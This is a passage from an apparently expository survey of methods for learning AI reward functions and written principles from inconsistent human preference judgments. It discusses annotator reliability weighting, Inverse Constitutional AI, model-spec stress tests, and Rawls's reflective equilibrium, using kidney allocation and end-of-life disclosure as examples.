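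The experiment shows that the method can undo flips when trustworthy labels exist. Pan and colleagues created the flips themselves and treated the original labels as clean, although the original UltraFeedback scores came from GPT-4. They also leave comparisons to future work. Deciding which labels to trust is harder. One of their examples compares a response that offers practical help with one that offers empathy, and they count a preference for empathy as noise if the "true preference" favours practical help. If a developer asked an expert to supply clean labels for the case of the dying father, the labels would reflect the expert's values, and the algorithm would treat other people's disagreement with them as error.

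### Weighting annotators by reliability

A developer without trusted labels can try to work out which annotators to trust from how they agree with each other. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) assumes that every comparison has a true answer (A is better, B is better, or a tie) and that each annotator reports it with a certain accuracy. The algorithm estimates the true answers from the current accuracies, re-estimates the accuracies from those answers, and repeats.

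Suppose one annotator is right 90% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time. The first chooses A and the others choose B. Leaving out ties, and if neither answer was more likely beforehand, the odds in favour of A are

(0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4) / (0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6) = 4

so the algorithm sides with the more reliable annotator against the majority. It also gives pairs less weight in training when reliable annotators disagree about them, although even an evenly disputed pair keeps half of its full weight. It drops pairs that it considers ties.

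Huang and colleagues applied the method to two datasets in which several people judged each pair. They trained two small language models on the results and tested them on automatic benchmarks. With the MultiPref dataset, adding the method to DPO raised Llama-3-8B's win rate on the Arena-Hard benchmark from 43.7% to 46.6%. Simply removing the pairs that annotators felt least sure about raised it to 45.2%. Most of the other gains were also modest, and a few results got slightly worse. For example, Qwen2.5-7B's win rate on the same benchmark fell from 78.2% to 77.1%.

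The main risk is that the algorithm will rate annotators as unreliable because they hold minority values. Suppose 80% of annotators always prefer the franker of two answers and 20% always prefer the gentler one. Starting from the majority's answers, the algorithm will estimate that the frank answer is truly better and that the minority is nearly always wrong, with a reliability near zero. It will then count a minority vote for the gentle answer as further evidence for the frank one, so a pair that split annotators four to one will look unanimous and get the highest weight in training.

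Real annotators are less extreme. In MultiPref, most had reliability scores between 0.5 and 0.8, and the lowest scores mostly belonged to people who had labelled very few pairs. But a milder version of the problem could arise if a minority agreed with everyone else about facts but not about candour. The algorithm would then give these annotators a mediocre score and give their votes on both less weight.

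Huang and colleagues write that they don't mean the inferred preference to be a single objectively correct answer, but the training procedure uses it as one. Their experiments don't show whether minority views were lost, but the method did remove many more pairs as ties than simple voting would (29% instead of 12% in MultiPref, and 32% instead of 12% in the other dataset). Some of those pairs were probably careless labels, and others were probably hard cases. As with the filtered harm labels described earlier, higher agreement among the remaining labels doesn't show that they are closer to what people value. It would be safer to measure reliability on questions with known answers and use the scores only for similar questions.

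### Measuring the strength of a preference

Extra information about each choice can help when the choice alone provides too little. People tend to answer faster when their preference is stronger, so response times might indicate the size of a reward gap. But they also depend on the person's reading speed and the length of the answers. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares response times only within a group, such as one annotator's choices, and uses only their order.

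Their method ranks the comparisons in a group from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to give larger gaps to the faster ones. Suppose an annotator made one choice in 1.2 seconds and another in 2.3. If s₁ and s₂ are the reward gaps in favour of the answers she chose, the model assigns this ranking the probability

exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + 1) × exp(s₂) / (exp(s₂) + 1)

Each 1 stands for a gap of zero, which the method places at the bottom of the ranking to keep the other gaps positive. With s₁ = 2 and s₂ = 1, the probability is 49%. Reversing the gaps lowers it to 22%, so training favours giving the faster choice the larger gap. If a group contains only one comparison, the formula becomes the Bradley–Terry model.

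In simulations where response times reflected preference strength, the method needed only 61–83% as much data as the Bradley–Terry model for the same performance. Kaufmann and colleagues found that real response times didn't help on MultiPref, and suggest that the times were uninformative because annotators also had to rate their preferences and give reasons. Using annotators' own statements that a preference was "slight" or "clear" gave 0.6 percentage points higher accuracy on RewardBench 2, a test for reward models, but the difference was not statistically significant.

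Ranking comparisons by how many of the four annotators agreed worked better. Kaufmann and colleagues found that it raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 3.0 points and matched the Bradley–Terry model with about 30% fewer pairs. Agreement therefore helps predict which response people will prefer, but like an error rate, it may not measure how strongly they prefer it. In the Pell Grant example, ranking by agreement would strengthen the majority's mild preference.

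#### Quality thresholds

A developer may also want to know how much people's opinions of a response vary. As explained earlier, two thresholds such as "acceptable" and "good" can determine both the average and the spread of each response's reward. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* tests this on four datasets in which annotators disagreed. Without the thresholds, the model's estimates of average and spread were strongly correlated, which suggests it had not separated them. Adding the thresholds weakened the correlation.

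Accuracy usually improved too. A small Llama model trained on MultiPref scored 73% on the original RewardBench without thresholds and between 78% and 82% with them. Training with half of the threshold labels gave nearly the same benefit. On another benchmark, though, one version with thresholds scored slightly below the plain Bradley–Terry model (58.2% against 59.3%).

The threshold labels in these experiments came from an existing reward model or from AI judges, and the simpler models didn't have access to them. Some of the improvement may therefore come from copying the judgments of a stronger model. The results don't show how well the method would work if people supplied the labels.

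Knowing the spread lets a developer choose responses more cautiously. Suppose one response has an average reward of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, while another has an average of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The first is better on average, but if rewards follow a normal distribution, one judgment in ten would put the first below −0.28 and the second below 0.54. When the researchers selected responses by such low-end scores instead of the average, a separate reward model rated the selected responses higher. For a hard case, this rule would favour answers that few people strongly dislike, so using it is a choice about how to treat disagreement.

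### Choosing which comparisons to collect

A developer who can still collect data can choose comparisons that rule out as many reward functions as possible. *Online Compatible Reward Identification from Preference Feedback* (Drago, Mussi and Metelli, 2026) studies how many comparisons it takes to find all the reward functions that fit a person's preferences.

If the judge makes no errors, the task is to put the options in order. If the developer must choose all the questions in advance, the judge may have to compare every pair, which means 4,950 comparisons for 100 options. A developer who chooses each question after seeing the previous answers needs only several hundred, because the problem is the same as sorting a list. If A beats B and B beats C, the developer doesn't need to ask about A and C. But Drago and colleagues prove that if the developer leaves out even one necessary question,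 a reward function that fits all the other answers can, in the worst case, be wrong about an option by the full range of possible rewards.

If the judge errs as the Bradley–Terry model describes, 99 pairs are enough to link 100 options in a chain, though the judge must compare each pair many times. The choice rates give the reward gap for each link, and adding these gaps gives the gap between any two options. The best chain links options that are next to each other in the ranking. Suppose three options have rewards of 0, 4 and 8. The judge will pick the worse of two neighbours about once in 56 comparisons, but will pick the worst over the best only about once in 3,000, which makes that gap very hard to measure directly.

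The developer doesn't know the ranking beforehand, so the algorithm starts with all the pairs and collects answers to each in turn. It drops a pair once that pair almost certainly doesn't belong in the best chain. Drago and colleagues note that it is strange for the mildest preferences to be the most informative, and suggest that this may be a weakness of the Bradley–Terry model. This is also a practical problem, because people may waver between options they value almost equally due to limited attention or unsettled values instead of random error.

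Asking as few questions as possible can hide cyclic preferences. If a developer only asks a person to compare A with B and B with C, the answers can't form a cycle. Similarly, a developer who sorts options by inferring that A beats C from the other two answers will never find out that the person prefers C to A. A few extra comparisons, such as A with C, would make the design slightly less efficient but would allow the developer to test whether a reward function exists.

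### Training people and rewording the question

A developer can try to get people to answer in the way the algorithm assumes, instead of changing the algorithm to fit people. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, using a driving game like the one Knox and colleagues used earlier. They tried to make participants' choices follow either summed reward or regret, which is how far a drive falls short of the best one available.

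Participants first saw either the summed reward or the regret of each drive. Both displays moved their choices towards the intended model, even though nobody told them to use the numbers. This was only a proof of concept, because a developer who could calculate these numbers would already know the reward.

Training people was more practical. The researchers taught one group of ten to calculate summed reward and another to calculate regret, and both groups then followed the intended model more closely than a control group. They repeated the experiment, but trained people in the driving game and had them make comparisons in a different game about a spaceship. The training in summed reward carried over, but the training in regret did not. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret tired people out, and the participants reported more difficulty concentrating. The control group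 also followed regret fairly closely without training, which left less room for improvement.

The easiest change was to reword the question. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" Nine other people answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and their choices shifted slightly but significantly towards summed reward. Another nine answered "Which path reflects better decision-making?", and their shift towards regret was not significant. In a version of the game with random events, a question intended to focus people on expected outcomes instead shifted their choices significantly towards regret. These groups are small, but the last result suggests that developers should test a new question before relying on it.

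Choices that fit the assumed model better usually led to better learned rewards. In most of the experiments, algorithms trained on the influenced choices produced near-optimal driving more often than those trained on the control group's choices. One exception was the group trained in summed reward in the original game, whose choices followed the model closely but led to worse driving. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to limits on what summed-reward comparisons can identify.

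One objection to these methods is that they shape the preferences they are supposed to measure. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that the methods change how people express a reward function, not the reward function itself. This is a good reply for the driving game, where the researchers had taught everyone the rewards and could check the results against them. It is weaker for moral cases. In the case of the dying father, asking "Which answer is more honest?" would probably favour answer A, and asking "Which answer is kinder?" might favour B. Either question might produce more consistent labels than "Which answer is better?", but by choosing it the developer would have decided which value counts. If people construct their preferences as they answer, they may also have no earlier preference for the wording to leave unchanged.

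Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues partly accept this point. They describe judgments in RLHF as survey measurements rather than observations of stable preferences, and cite experiments in which people changed their answers because they believed they were training an AI system. They also suggest deliberately asking several questions. For example, someone may think winning the lottery is better than losing it and also think buying a ticket is a bad decision. These judgments don't conflict, and together they reveal more than either alone. A developer could likewise ask separately about honesty and kindness, though someone would still have to decide how to weigh them.

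### Keeping the uncertainty

A developer can also accept that the labels fit several reward functions and choose the option with the best worst-case result. Lazzati and Metelli, whose rule limited the loss in the earlier gambling example, also use that rule to estimate how much someone prefers one policy to another. Their algorithm finds the lowest and highest values that the compatible reward functions allow for this preference and reports the midpoint.

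They illustrate this with a simulated person, Alice, who values three objects on a road differently. The learner gets six pieces of information about her preferences. Across the reward functions compatible with this information, the value to Alice of always steering right minus that of always steering left ranges from −0.62 to 1.02. The algorithm returns the midpoint, 0.20, which could be wrong by up to 0.82. The true difference is 0.39. A learner that picked any compatible reward function could be wrong by up to 1.64, twice the midpoint's maximum error.

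The range is more informative than the midpoint here because it includes both positive and negative values, which means the six pieces of information don't establish which policy Alice prefers. A system that tracked the range could detect this and ask her another question before acting, while picking a single reward function would discard the evidence that a question was needed.

This approach works well when people have said too little, but not when they contradict themselves. The algorithm treats each comparison as a fact about the reward. If an annotator prefers A on Monday and B on Friday, A's reward must be at least as high as B's and no higher, so the algorithm would rule out every reward function that doesn't score the two answers equally. A cycle would similarly force all three answers to have the same reward. Lazzati and Metelli's guarantees don't cover such cases, because they require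 a reward function that satisfies every comparison with some margin.

A developer could relax the constraints and keep every reward function that makes the recorded choices reasonably probable. But that requires a model of how people err, so the developer again has to tell errors from values. The developer must also decide which reward functions to consider. If these include a function and its opposite, the worst-case rule can do little except select a compromise between them.

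The table lists what each method assumes and the kind of inconsistency it can handle if the assumption holds.

| Method | Added assumption | Inconsistency it handles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Corrected loss with known flip rates | The flip rates are accurate | Random flips |
| CleanRM (Pan and colleagues) | A few labels are correct, and similar responses have similar flip rates | Flips that are more common for some responses |
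| Reliability weighting (Huang and colleagues) | Each comparison has one true answer | Careless or unskilled annotators |
| Strength signals (Kaufmann and colleagues) | Faster or more widely shared choices reflect larger reward gaps | Random error that varies with the strength of the preference |
| Quality thresholds (*Variance-aware Reward Modeling*) | "Acceptable" and "good" mean the same thing throughout | Opinions that vary more about some responses than others |
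| Choosing comparisons (Drago and colleagues) | A reward function exists, and errors follow the Bradley–Terry model | Random error on close calls |
| Training and rewording (Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues) | The change affects people's answers but not their values | Different interpretations of the question |
| Worst-case choice (Lazzati and Metelli) | The true reward function is among those considered | None directly; it handles gaps in the data |

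## Turning judgments about cases into written principles

A reward model might score answer A at 1.3 and answer B at 1.1, which ranks A first but gives nobody a reason to accept or reject the ranking. The developer could instead use the same judgments to write a principle, such as "Before advising a family to disclose bad news, find out how much the patient wants to know." A doctor could object that a patient who keeps asking questions has already shown what he wants, and the developer could then edit the principle. The developer could also apply it to a case the annotators never saw, such as a woman who asks whether to tell her adult son about a genetic test result.

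A readable rule matters most when there are no known correct answers to compare a model's decisions with. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) points out that kidney allocation has no such "ground truth", so people can validate a model only by examining how it reaches its decisions. The paper quotes a participant in an earlier interview study who worried that AI systems "don't think like a human".

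### Inverse Constitutional AI

Constitutional AI uses written principles to judge responses. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) presents a five-step algorithm that does the reverse. It takes existing judgments and looks for a short list of principles that would let a language model reproduce as many of those judgments as possible.

1. **Generate.** A language model sees one comparison and the annotator's choice, and proposes principles that would explain it, such as "select the more polite output". Repeating this for every comparison produces a large pool of candidates.
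2. **Cluster.** A second model converts each candidate into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the algorithm groups candidates whose numbers are similar.
3. **Remove duplicates.** The algorithm keeps one randomly chosen candidate from each group.
4. **Test.** A language model applies each remaining principle to each comparison and records whether it favours the first response, favours the second or is irrelevant. The algorithm checks these votes against the annotators' choices.
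5. **Filter.** The algorithm drops principles that don't help to reproduce the choices, and those that are relevant to fewer than 10% of comparisons. It ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect ones and keeps the top few.

To test the finished list, the researchers gave it to a language model and counted how many of the original choices the model reproduced. They used GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o, which are now old, so the exact scores are mainly of historical interest. In one experiment, they reversed all the human choices in a dataset called AlpacaEval. Without any principles, GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed choices. With principles drawn from 65 of them, it agreed with 66% of a separate set of reversed choices, so the list clearly carried information about the choices. With the original choices, the principles made almost no difference because GPT-4o already agreed with most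 annotators. A high score on ordinary data is therefore weak evidence that the principles helped.

The researchers also used the method to look for biases, testing suspicious principles on about 13,000 comparisons. One principle favours a response that is "overly lengthy and lacks brevity". It applied to about 97% of comparisons in both Chatbot Arena and PRISM, and matched 57–58% of the choices there. Few annotators would defend this principle, and a developer who sees it in the list can delete it, whereas the same bias in a reward model could go unnoticed.

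Findeis and colleagues caution that a principle may match people's choices without being their reason for them. For example, a principle favoring longer answers may match the choices of annotators who wanted more information, which usually takes more words.

### The same principles, applied in different ways

In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) argue that a list of principles is not yet a decision rule. They divide the work into three roles. A discoverer proposes the principles. An annotator, here a language model, decides whether each principle favours option A, favours option B or doesn't apply. An executor then combines these votes into a choice.

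Suppose a list of principles includes honesty, gentleness and respect for the patient's wishes. In the case of the dying father, the annotator model might rate answer A as more honest and answer B as better on the other two. An executor that counts votes will choose B, while one that ranks honesty first will choose A. A language model given the whole list will also choose one, but it has to set the weight of each principle itself.

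Clifford and colleagues measured how much this matters with six language models and three datasets (AlpacaEval, Chatbot Arena and PRISM). For each of the 18 combinations, they selected a list of up to 30 principles and tested it on comparisons not used to choose it. They also tried a refined version of the method that tests each candidate principle on a small sample, discards the poor ones early, and has a language model rewrite the mediocre ones after seeing where they succeeded and failed.

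| Average result on new comparisons | Original principles | Refined principles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human choices matched by a language model reading the list | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Human choices matched by a majority vote of the principles | 60.7% | 64.6% |
| Agreement between those two executors | 73.4% | 78.4% |
| Agreement between different models on whether a principle applies | 82.8% | 80.9% |
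| Agreement between different models on which response it favours | 72.2% | 73.0% |

Guessing would match 50% of the choices, so a list that matches about 65% explains some of them but leaves many unexplained. The first three rows also show how often both executors missed the human choice. With the original principles, the two executors disagreed on 26.6% of comparisons, and exactly one of them matched the human choice each time. Given their overall scores, both must have matched it on about 49% of comparisons and both missed it on about 24%. Refinement made the executors agree more often and raised the share that both matched to 54%, but both still missed 24%. Some of those missed choices may be mistakes that no good principle should reproduce.

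Refinement seems to help partly by adding exceptions to the principles. One rewritten principle favours concrete details about a product's features unless the user has asked for brevity. Such exceptions leave less for the executor to decide, which may be why refinement improved simple vote counting by about four points but the language model by only one.

The last row of the table shows how consistently models interpreted the principles. When two models both marked an original principle as applicable, their answers about which response it favoured matched 72% of the time. When a single model repeated the task, its answers matched 80.5% of the time, so random variation explains much of the disagreement between models but probably not all of it. Refining the principles barely changed the agreement between models.

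The weakest model, GPT-5.4-nano, accounts for a good part of the gap. It agreed with the others only about 66% of the time on the original principles, while DeepSeek v3.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o agreed with one another 78–80% of the time. These figures have wide margins of error, but they suggest that more capable models may interpret the same principle more similarly. None of the six models is among the strongest of late 2026.

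### What a list leaves out

A developer could try to write the missing instructions for handling conflicts. But if each of 30 principles favours either A or B, there are 2³⁰ possible combinations, about a billion, which is too many to settle one by one. Ranking the principles would settle them all at once, but a trivial advantage in honesty would then outweigh a large advantage in everything ranked below it. Numerical weights avoid this problem, but they turn the list back into a reward function, and the developer again has to infer the weights from people's choices.

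Making the rule easy to read can also bias its content. Clifford and colleagues compare two kinds of rules written as decision trees, which reach a choice through a series of questions. For 31 principles, a tree that follows a fixed order of priority needs only 63 endpoints, while one that reproduces a majority vote exactly needs at least 2¹⁵, or 32,768. A developer who insists on a short tree will therefore tend to get strict priorities, even if the people who made the judgments were weighing many small considerations.

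*The Specification Trap* (2025) makes a sharper criticism of constitutions that tell a system to be both helpful and harmless. Some requests have no response that is fully both, and the text doesn't specify which instruction takes priority. Training then produces some balance between them in the network's weights, where nobody can read or dispute it. This undermines the main advantage of written principles in the cases where people disagree.

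More detailed documents have similar problems. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, generated over 300,000 requests that each force a trade-off between two values. In one, a user asks for a paragraph promising the company's board that a move to cloud computing will definitely halve its IT costs, with no caveats. The researchers collected answers from twelve models and scored how strongly each answer favoured each value. The models differed substantially on more than 70,000 of the requests.

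The researchers then checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's own Model Spec, using three language models as judges. On the requests where the five models disagreed most, all five had problems complying 9.7% of the time, compared with 0.7% where they disagreed least. If the document gave clear guidance, a varied set of answers should usually include an acceptable one, so a failure by all five suggests a problem in the document. The researchers did find principles that contradicted each other. The judges also interpreted the text differently, and any two agreed on only about 70% of verdicts. The models and judges date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

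*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) compares the problem to legal interpretation, where general rules don't settle their own meaning. Drawing on the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, it suggests combining principles with examples. Examples that seem to contradict each other may express the same value, since a value can support different practices at different times. Doctors might withhold a cancer diagnosis in one period and disclose it in another, in each case out of concern for the patient. Recording the principle "show concern for the patient" with both cases preserves this history and keeps the cases from looking inconsistent.

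### Two rules that fit the same cases

Even a complete and unambiguous rule may not be the one behind people's judgments. Suppose someone has decided four kidney cases, and two rules fit all four decisions. Under the weighing rule, each patient's score is the years of life gained plus twice the years spent waiting, and the patient with the higher score gets the kidney. Under the priority rule, a patient who has waited at least ten years goes ahead of one who hasn't, and the same scores decide all other cases.

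| Case | Patient A | Patient B | Weighing rule | Priority rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Past | Gains 20 years, waited 2 | Gains 10 years, waited 4 | A (24 to 18) | A |
| Past | Gains 15 years, waited 3 | Gains 10 years, waited 9 | B (28 to 21) | B |
| Past | Gains 15 years, waited 11 | Gains 20 years, waited 5 | A (37 to 30) | A |
| Past | Gains 15 years, waited 4 | Gains 5 years, waited 12 | B (29 to 23) | B |
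| New | Gains 5 years, waited 11 | Gains 25 years, waited 4 | B (33 to 27) | A |

The rules give different answers in the new case because one patient has waited a long time and the other would benefit much more. None of the past cases has this combination. Another thousand cases like the first four would not show which rule the person follows, even if the person never made a mistake.

Asking about the new case only partly settles which rule the person follows. If the person chooses A, the weighing rule in the table is wrong. But someone who counts each year of waiting as three or four years of life would make the same choice in all five cases without giving anything strict priority. The priority rule would also remain vague, because any threshold above 4 years and up to 11 would fit. To rule out weighing, the developer needs a more extreme case, such as a patient who has waited 11 years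 and would gain 1, against a patient who has waited 4 and would gain 40. Any weight on waiting small enough to fit the first past case would favour the second patient.

The cases that help distinguish between rules are also the ones where a single answer is least dependable. If a person gives their usual answer 86% of the time, the majority of three independent answers will be the usual one about 95% of the time. A developer who wants to distinguish between rules should therefore ask about a few revealing cases and repeat each question.

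The same problem appears in real data. Clifford and colleagues used two language models to extract separate lists of principles from PRISM. The lists matched 65.7% and 66.0% of new choices but had little in common. One favoured responses that express understanding of the user's concern, while the other favoured responses that invite the user to say more. Neither list is better supported as an account of what the annotators cared about.

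Cousins and colleagues fitted many kinds of model to the kidney choices that Boerstler and colleagues had collected. In the smaller of the two studies, models that added up weighted features and models that could include thresholds both reached 90% accuracy on new choices. One participant seemed to care mainly whether a patient had any dependents, and to consider life expectancy only when there were none. The fitted model that showed this pattern predicted 78% of the participant's choices, and a standard weighted model without it predicted 76%, a difference within the margin of error.

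Nobody knows the true rule behind real participants' choices, so Cousins and colleagues also simulated a person who gave one point for the larger gain in life expectancy, one for having dependents and one for waiting more than six years, with some random error. The model that recovered these thresholds predicted 76% of choices, and the weighted model that missed them predicted 74%. Models with similar accuracy can therefore have very different rules.

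Some principles concern a whole pattern of decisions, as Flanigan and Si (2026) discuss in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*. Suppose someone thinks women should receive kidneys in proportion to their share of the waiting list. Whether the next kidney should go to a woman then depends on who received the others, but a question about two patients doesn't include that information. Flanigan and Si prove that comparisons of single cases can't reveal the strongest principles of this kind, even to a learner who knows that people may hold them. They suggest asking people about their principles directly and using the answers to interpret their choices.

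### The ceiling that inconsistency sets

A rule that depends only on the facts of the case gives the same answer whenever the case comes up. If a person gives their usual answer with probability s, the rule will match the person's answers at the rate

s, if the rule gives the usual answer

1 − s, if it gives the other one

Since s is at least one half, the best possible rate is s. On the hard kidney pairs in the study by Boerstler and colleagues, participants gave their usual answer about 86% of the time, so no fixed rule could be expected to match more than 86% of their answers. Across several cases, the best possible rate is the average of the best rates for each case. A system that imitated a person's inconsistency by giving the usual answer at random 86% of the time would match the person only 76% of the time, because two such answers differ 24% of the time.

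A model can exceed the ceiling by using information outside the case. If answers varied partly because of the order in which the patients appeared on the screen, a model given that order could predict more than 86% of answers, but it would be describing an error rather than a principle. A model can also exceed the ceiling by memorising the answers it learned from. Something similar probably explains why the majority vote in the experiment by Clifford and colleagues matched 69.5% of the choices used to select the principles but only 60.7% of new ones.

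A single rule for several people can match fewer of their answers than a separate rule for each person. On the kidney pair that divided participants 53% to 47%, a shared rule could match at most 53% of answers, while separate rules could match about 86%.

These limits affect how good a score of 65% really is. Suppose people who compare AI responses give their usual answer 80% of the time, as the small retest of ChatGPT users suggested. If a list gives the usual answer in a share u of cases, it matches

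0.8u + 0.2(1 − u)

of the recorded choices. For a score of 65%, u is 0.75. The list would then capture the person's usual judgment three times out of four, which is better than the raw score suggests but still leaves many failures that inconsistency can't explain. For pooled data, disagreement between people would account for some of those failures too.

#### Accuracy on easy cases

A high overall score can hide failure on hard cases. Suppose a test contains 90 easy cases, where the person gives the usual answer 99% of the time, and 10 hard ones, where the rate is 86%. A rule that gives the usual answer in every case scores

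0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.86 = 0.977

A rule that does so in every easy case but gives the opposite answer in every hard one scores

0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.14 = 0.905

The score of about 90% could mislead a developer who saw nothing else into thinking that the second rule had captured the person's values. Most sensible rules would pass the easy cases, since any rule that counts life expectancy and waiting time in a patient's favour will choose someone who leads on both. A more useful test would score hard cases separately and compare the result with how often people repeat their own answers to them. Most datasets don't allow this comparison, because annotators rarely judge the same case twice.

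### Stated rules and fitted rules

If choices can't determine the rule, researchers can ask people what rule they follow. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 people about kidney allocation. Half described thresholds or other rules that a simple weighted sum doesn't capture. A person who says waiting time matters only after six years gives information that hundreds of ordinary comparisons might not. But 4 of the 20 changed their opinions during the interview, and 6 expressed uncertainty about their judgments.

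*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) found that people can report how they make choices more accurately than many experts expect. Participants made 100 choices between homes to rent or between films, each described by nine attributes, then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. For a typical person, the correlation between these reports and weights fitted to the choices was 0.80–0.86 for homes and 0.57 for films. Other people who saw all of a participant's choices described the participant's rule less accurately than the participant did, so participants were probably not just inferring their rules from what they had chosen.

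Only about 40% of participants made choices that best fitted a standard weighing of all the attributes, and the rest used shortcuts such as deciding on a single attribute. Morris and colleagues argue that earlier studies underestimated self-knowledge because they fitted this weighing model to everyone, which created some of the apparent gap between what people said and what they did.

Other results are less encouraging. *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, a study of how parents choose schools, calculated that applying parents' stated weights would have changed 16% of 2,828 choices, though some of these were probably close calls that a small change in the weights would reverse. Parents' ratings of an attribute's importance also correlated only weakly with its fitted weight, at 0.39 on average. This correlation measures whether parents who gave an attribute a higher rating than other parents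 also gave it more weight, so it isn't comparable with the figures from Morris and colleagues, who measured whether each person knew which attributes mattered most to them.

In the larger kidney study, by Keswani and colleagues, people who completed all five sessions scored how much each feature influenced their decisions. The mismatch between these scores and the importance fitted to their choices was largest among people whose answers were most stable, apparently because they based their decisions on a few features but named several others as relevant. The difference between groups was barely significant and disappeared when people ranked the features instead. Still, people can evidently choose consistently without accurately describing the rule they use. They may think the extra features should count, in which case the stated rule would be an ideal they didn't follow.

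#### Stated priorities for AI responses

For AI responses, the match between stated and fitted rules depends heavily on how researchers measure the qualities people name. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1,396 PRISM participants who had said how much they cared about seven qualities, such as factuality, safety and creativity, before they rated any responses. The researchers first measured each quality from the text, using, for example, the frequency of numbers and capitalised words as a sign that a response was factual and informative. On average, people who gave a quality higher priority did not give detectably more weight to its textual measure.

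They did, however, give higher ratings to models that other participants had perceived as strong on that quality. So the first result partly reflects poor measures. The frequency of numbers and capitalised words, for instance, was almost unrelated to whether people found a response factual. A developer who relied on those measures alone might wrongly conclude that people don't act on their stated principles.

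Participants also tended to rate longer responses higher, although the survey had never asked about length. Among responses to the same prompt, an increase in length of one standard deviation was associated with a rating about 5.6 points higher on a 100-point scale. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight, so those requests provided information about their later ratings that their general priorities did not.

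Information about each person did little to help predict individual choices. A model that ignored differences between people ordered 65.8% of pairs correctly. Adding stated priorities produced no detectable improvement, and adding written feedback from a person's other conversations improved accuracy by only 0.13 percentage points. A better statistical model without any personal information improved it by 1.1 points. Participants had a median of only six conversations each, so more data might reveal more. For now, stated principles seem more useful for understanding what a person is trying to reward than for predicting their next choice.

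The wording of a principle may also matter. Ghafouri and colleagues warn that most people will agree that an AI system should "be helpful" or "respect autonomy", but that this may not be their considered view. They suggest testing whether people equally support "AI should be honest" and "AI should not deceive users", which they regard as logically equivalent. But someone could reasonably treat them differently. A chatbot that advises the daughter to say nothing unless her father asks might satisfy the second principle and, on some views of honesty, violate the first. Unequal support could therefore reflect a framing effect or a real distinction, and a developer would have to ask people about cases like this one to find out which.

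## Deciding which judgments about hard cases to trust

If a person picks one kidney patient on Monday and the other on Friday, a developer has to decide which answer an AI system should learn from. Keswani and colleagues raise this question about participants whose judgments changed between sessions. The system could follow the earlier preference, the later one, a combination of the two, or neither. The researchers argue that the right choice depends on why the answer changed, which a record of choices doesn't show.

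### Fatigue, shortcuts and changes of mind

Many participants relied on fewer features as the study went on. Mental fatigue could explain this, since concentrating on one or two features saves effort. If so, the earlier answers are the better guide, because people considered more of the information when they gave them. But people also tend to simplify how they decide with practice, as they work out what matters to them. If that explains the change, Keswani and colleagues think the later answers should count, because they express a better-formed preference.

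Someone may also change their mind for a reason. A participant who stops counting criminal records may have concluded that it isn't a hospital's job to punish people. In the data, this too would look like the participant using one fewer feature.

Other evidence could help to separate these explanations. The table gives what one would expect to see in each case.

| | Fatigue | Practised shortcut | Considered change |
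| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| When answers change | Late in a session, with recovery after rest | Gradually, over many cases | Often after a particular case or argument |
| Which answers change | Those that take effort | Those that depended on the neglected features | Those that involve the reconsidered feature |
| What the person says when shown both answers | The rested answer was better | Either the shortcut is fine or it left something out | The earlier answer was wrong, for a stated reason |

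Participants in the kidney study saw each repeated pair twice per session, so the data allow a rough check for fatigue. If tiredness caused the changes, answers should drift within a session and return to normal at the start of the next one.

A practised shortcut is harder to identify, because people may adopt it for convenience and later defend it as a principle. Researchers could check by showing them two patients who differ only in the feature people stopped using, such as a criminal record. Someone who always picks the patient without a record still cares about criminal records, at least as a tiebreaker.

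Participants who kept using many features present the same problem. They may not have settled on a preference yet, in which case Keswani and colleagues suggest showing them more cases and waiting. Or they may think such a high-stakes decision deserves full deliberation every time. In that case, a developer could use their current answers but should point out where they contradicted themselves.

Existing training methods each assume one explanation for inconsistent choices. Some give recent choices more weight, which works if the person changed their mind after reflection but would favour tired answers if fatigue was the cause. Others treat inconsistency as noise, which works for fatigue but would average away a change of mind. Keswani and colleagues therefore want researchers to collect people's reasons as well as their choices. Reasons are not conclusive evidence, since people can fail to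 notice when someone presents them with a choice they never made. A person can also have a reason for a change that makes their judgment worse, so a developer needs a way to assess the reasons too.

### Reflective equilibrium

In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, John Rawls (1951) proposed a method that begins by selecting the judgments that should count as evidence. He first describes competent judges. They have at least normal intelligence and know the relevant facts. They look for reasons on both sides, allow for their own biases, and can imagine each person's interests as if they were their own. Rawls doesn't require them to accept any particular principle. One argument for a principle will be that competent judges seem to follow it, which would be circular if following it were what made them competent.

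He then selects these people's "considered judgments". The judge must have nothing to gain or fear from the decision, must have looked into the facts and given everyone concerned a hearing, and must feel certain. The judgment must also be stable, meaning that competent judges decide similar cases the same way at other times. If a third of them decide one way, a third the other way, and the rest don't know, none of their judgments qualify. A judgment that someone reached by consciously applying an ethical principle doesn't qualify either, because it couldn't be an independent test of that principle. Rawls excludes hypothetical cases and prefers cases that aren't especially difficult.

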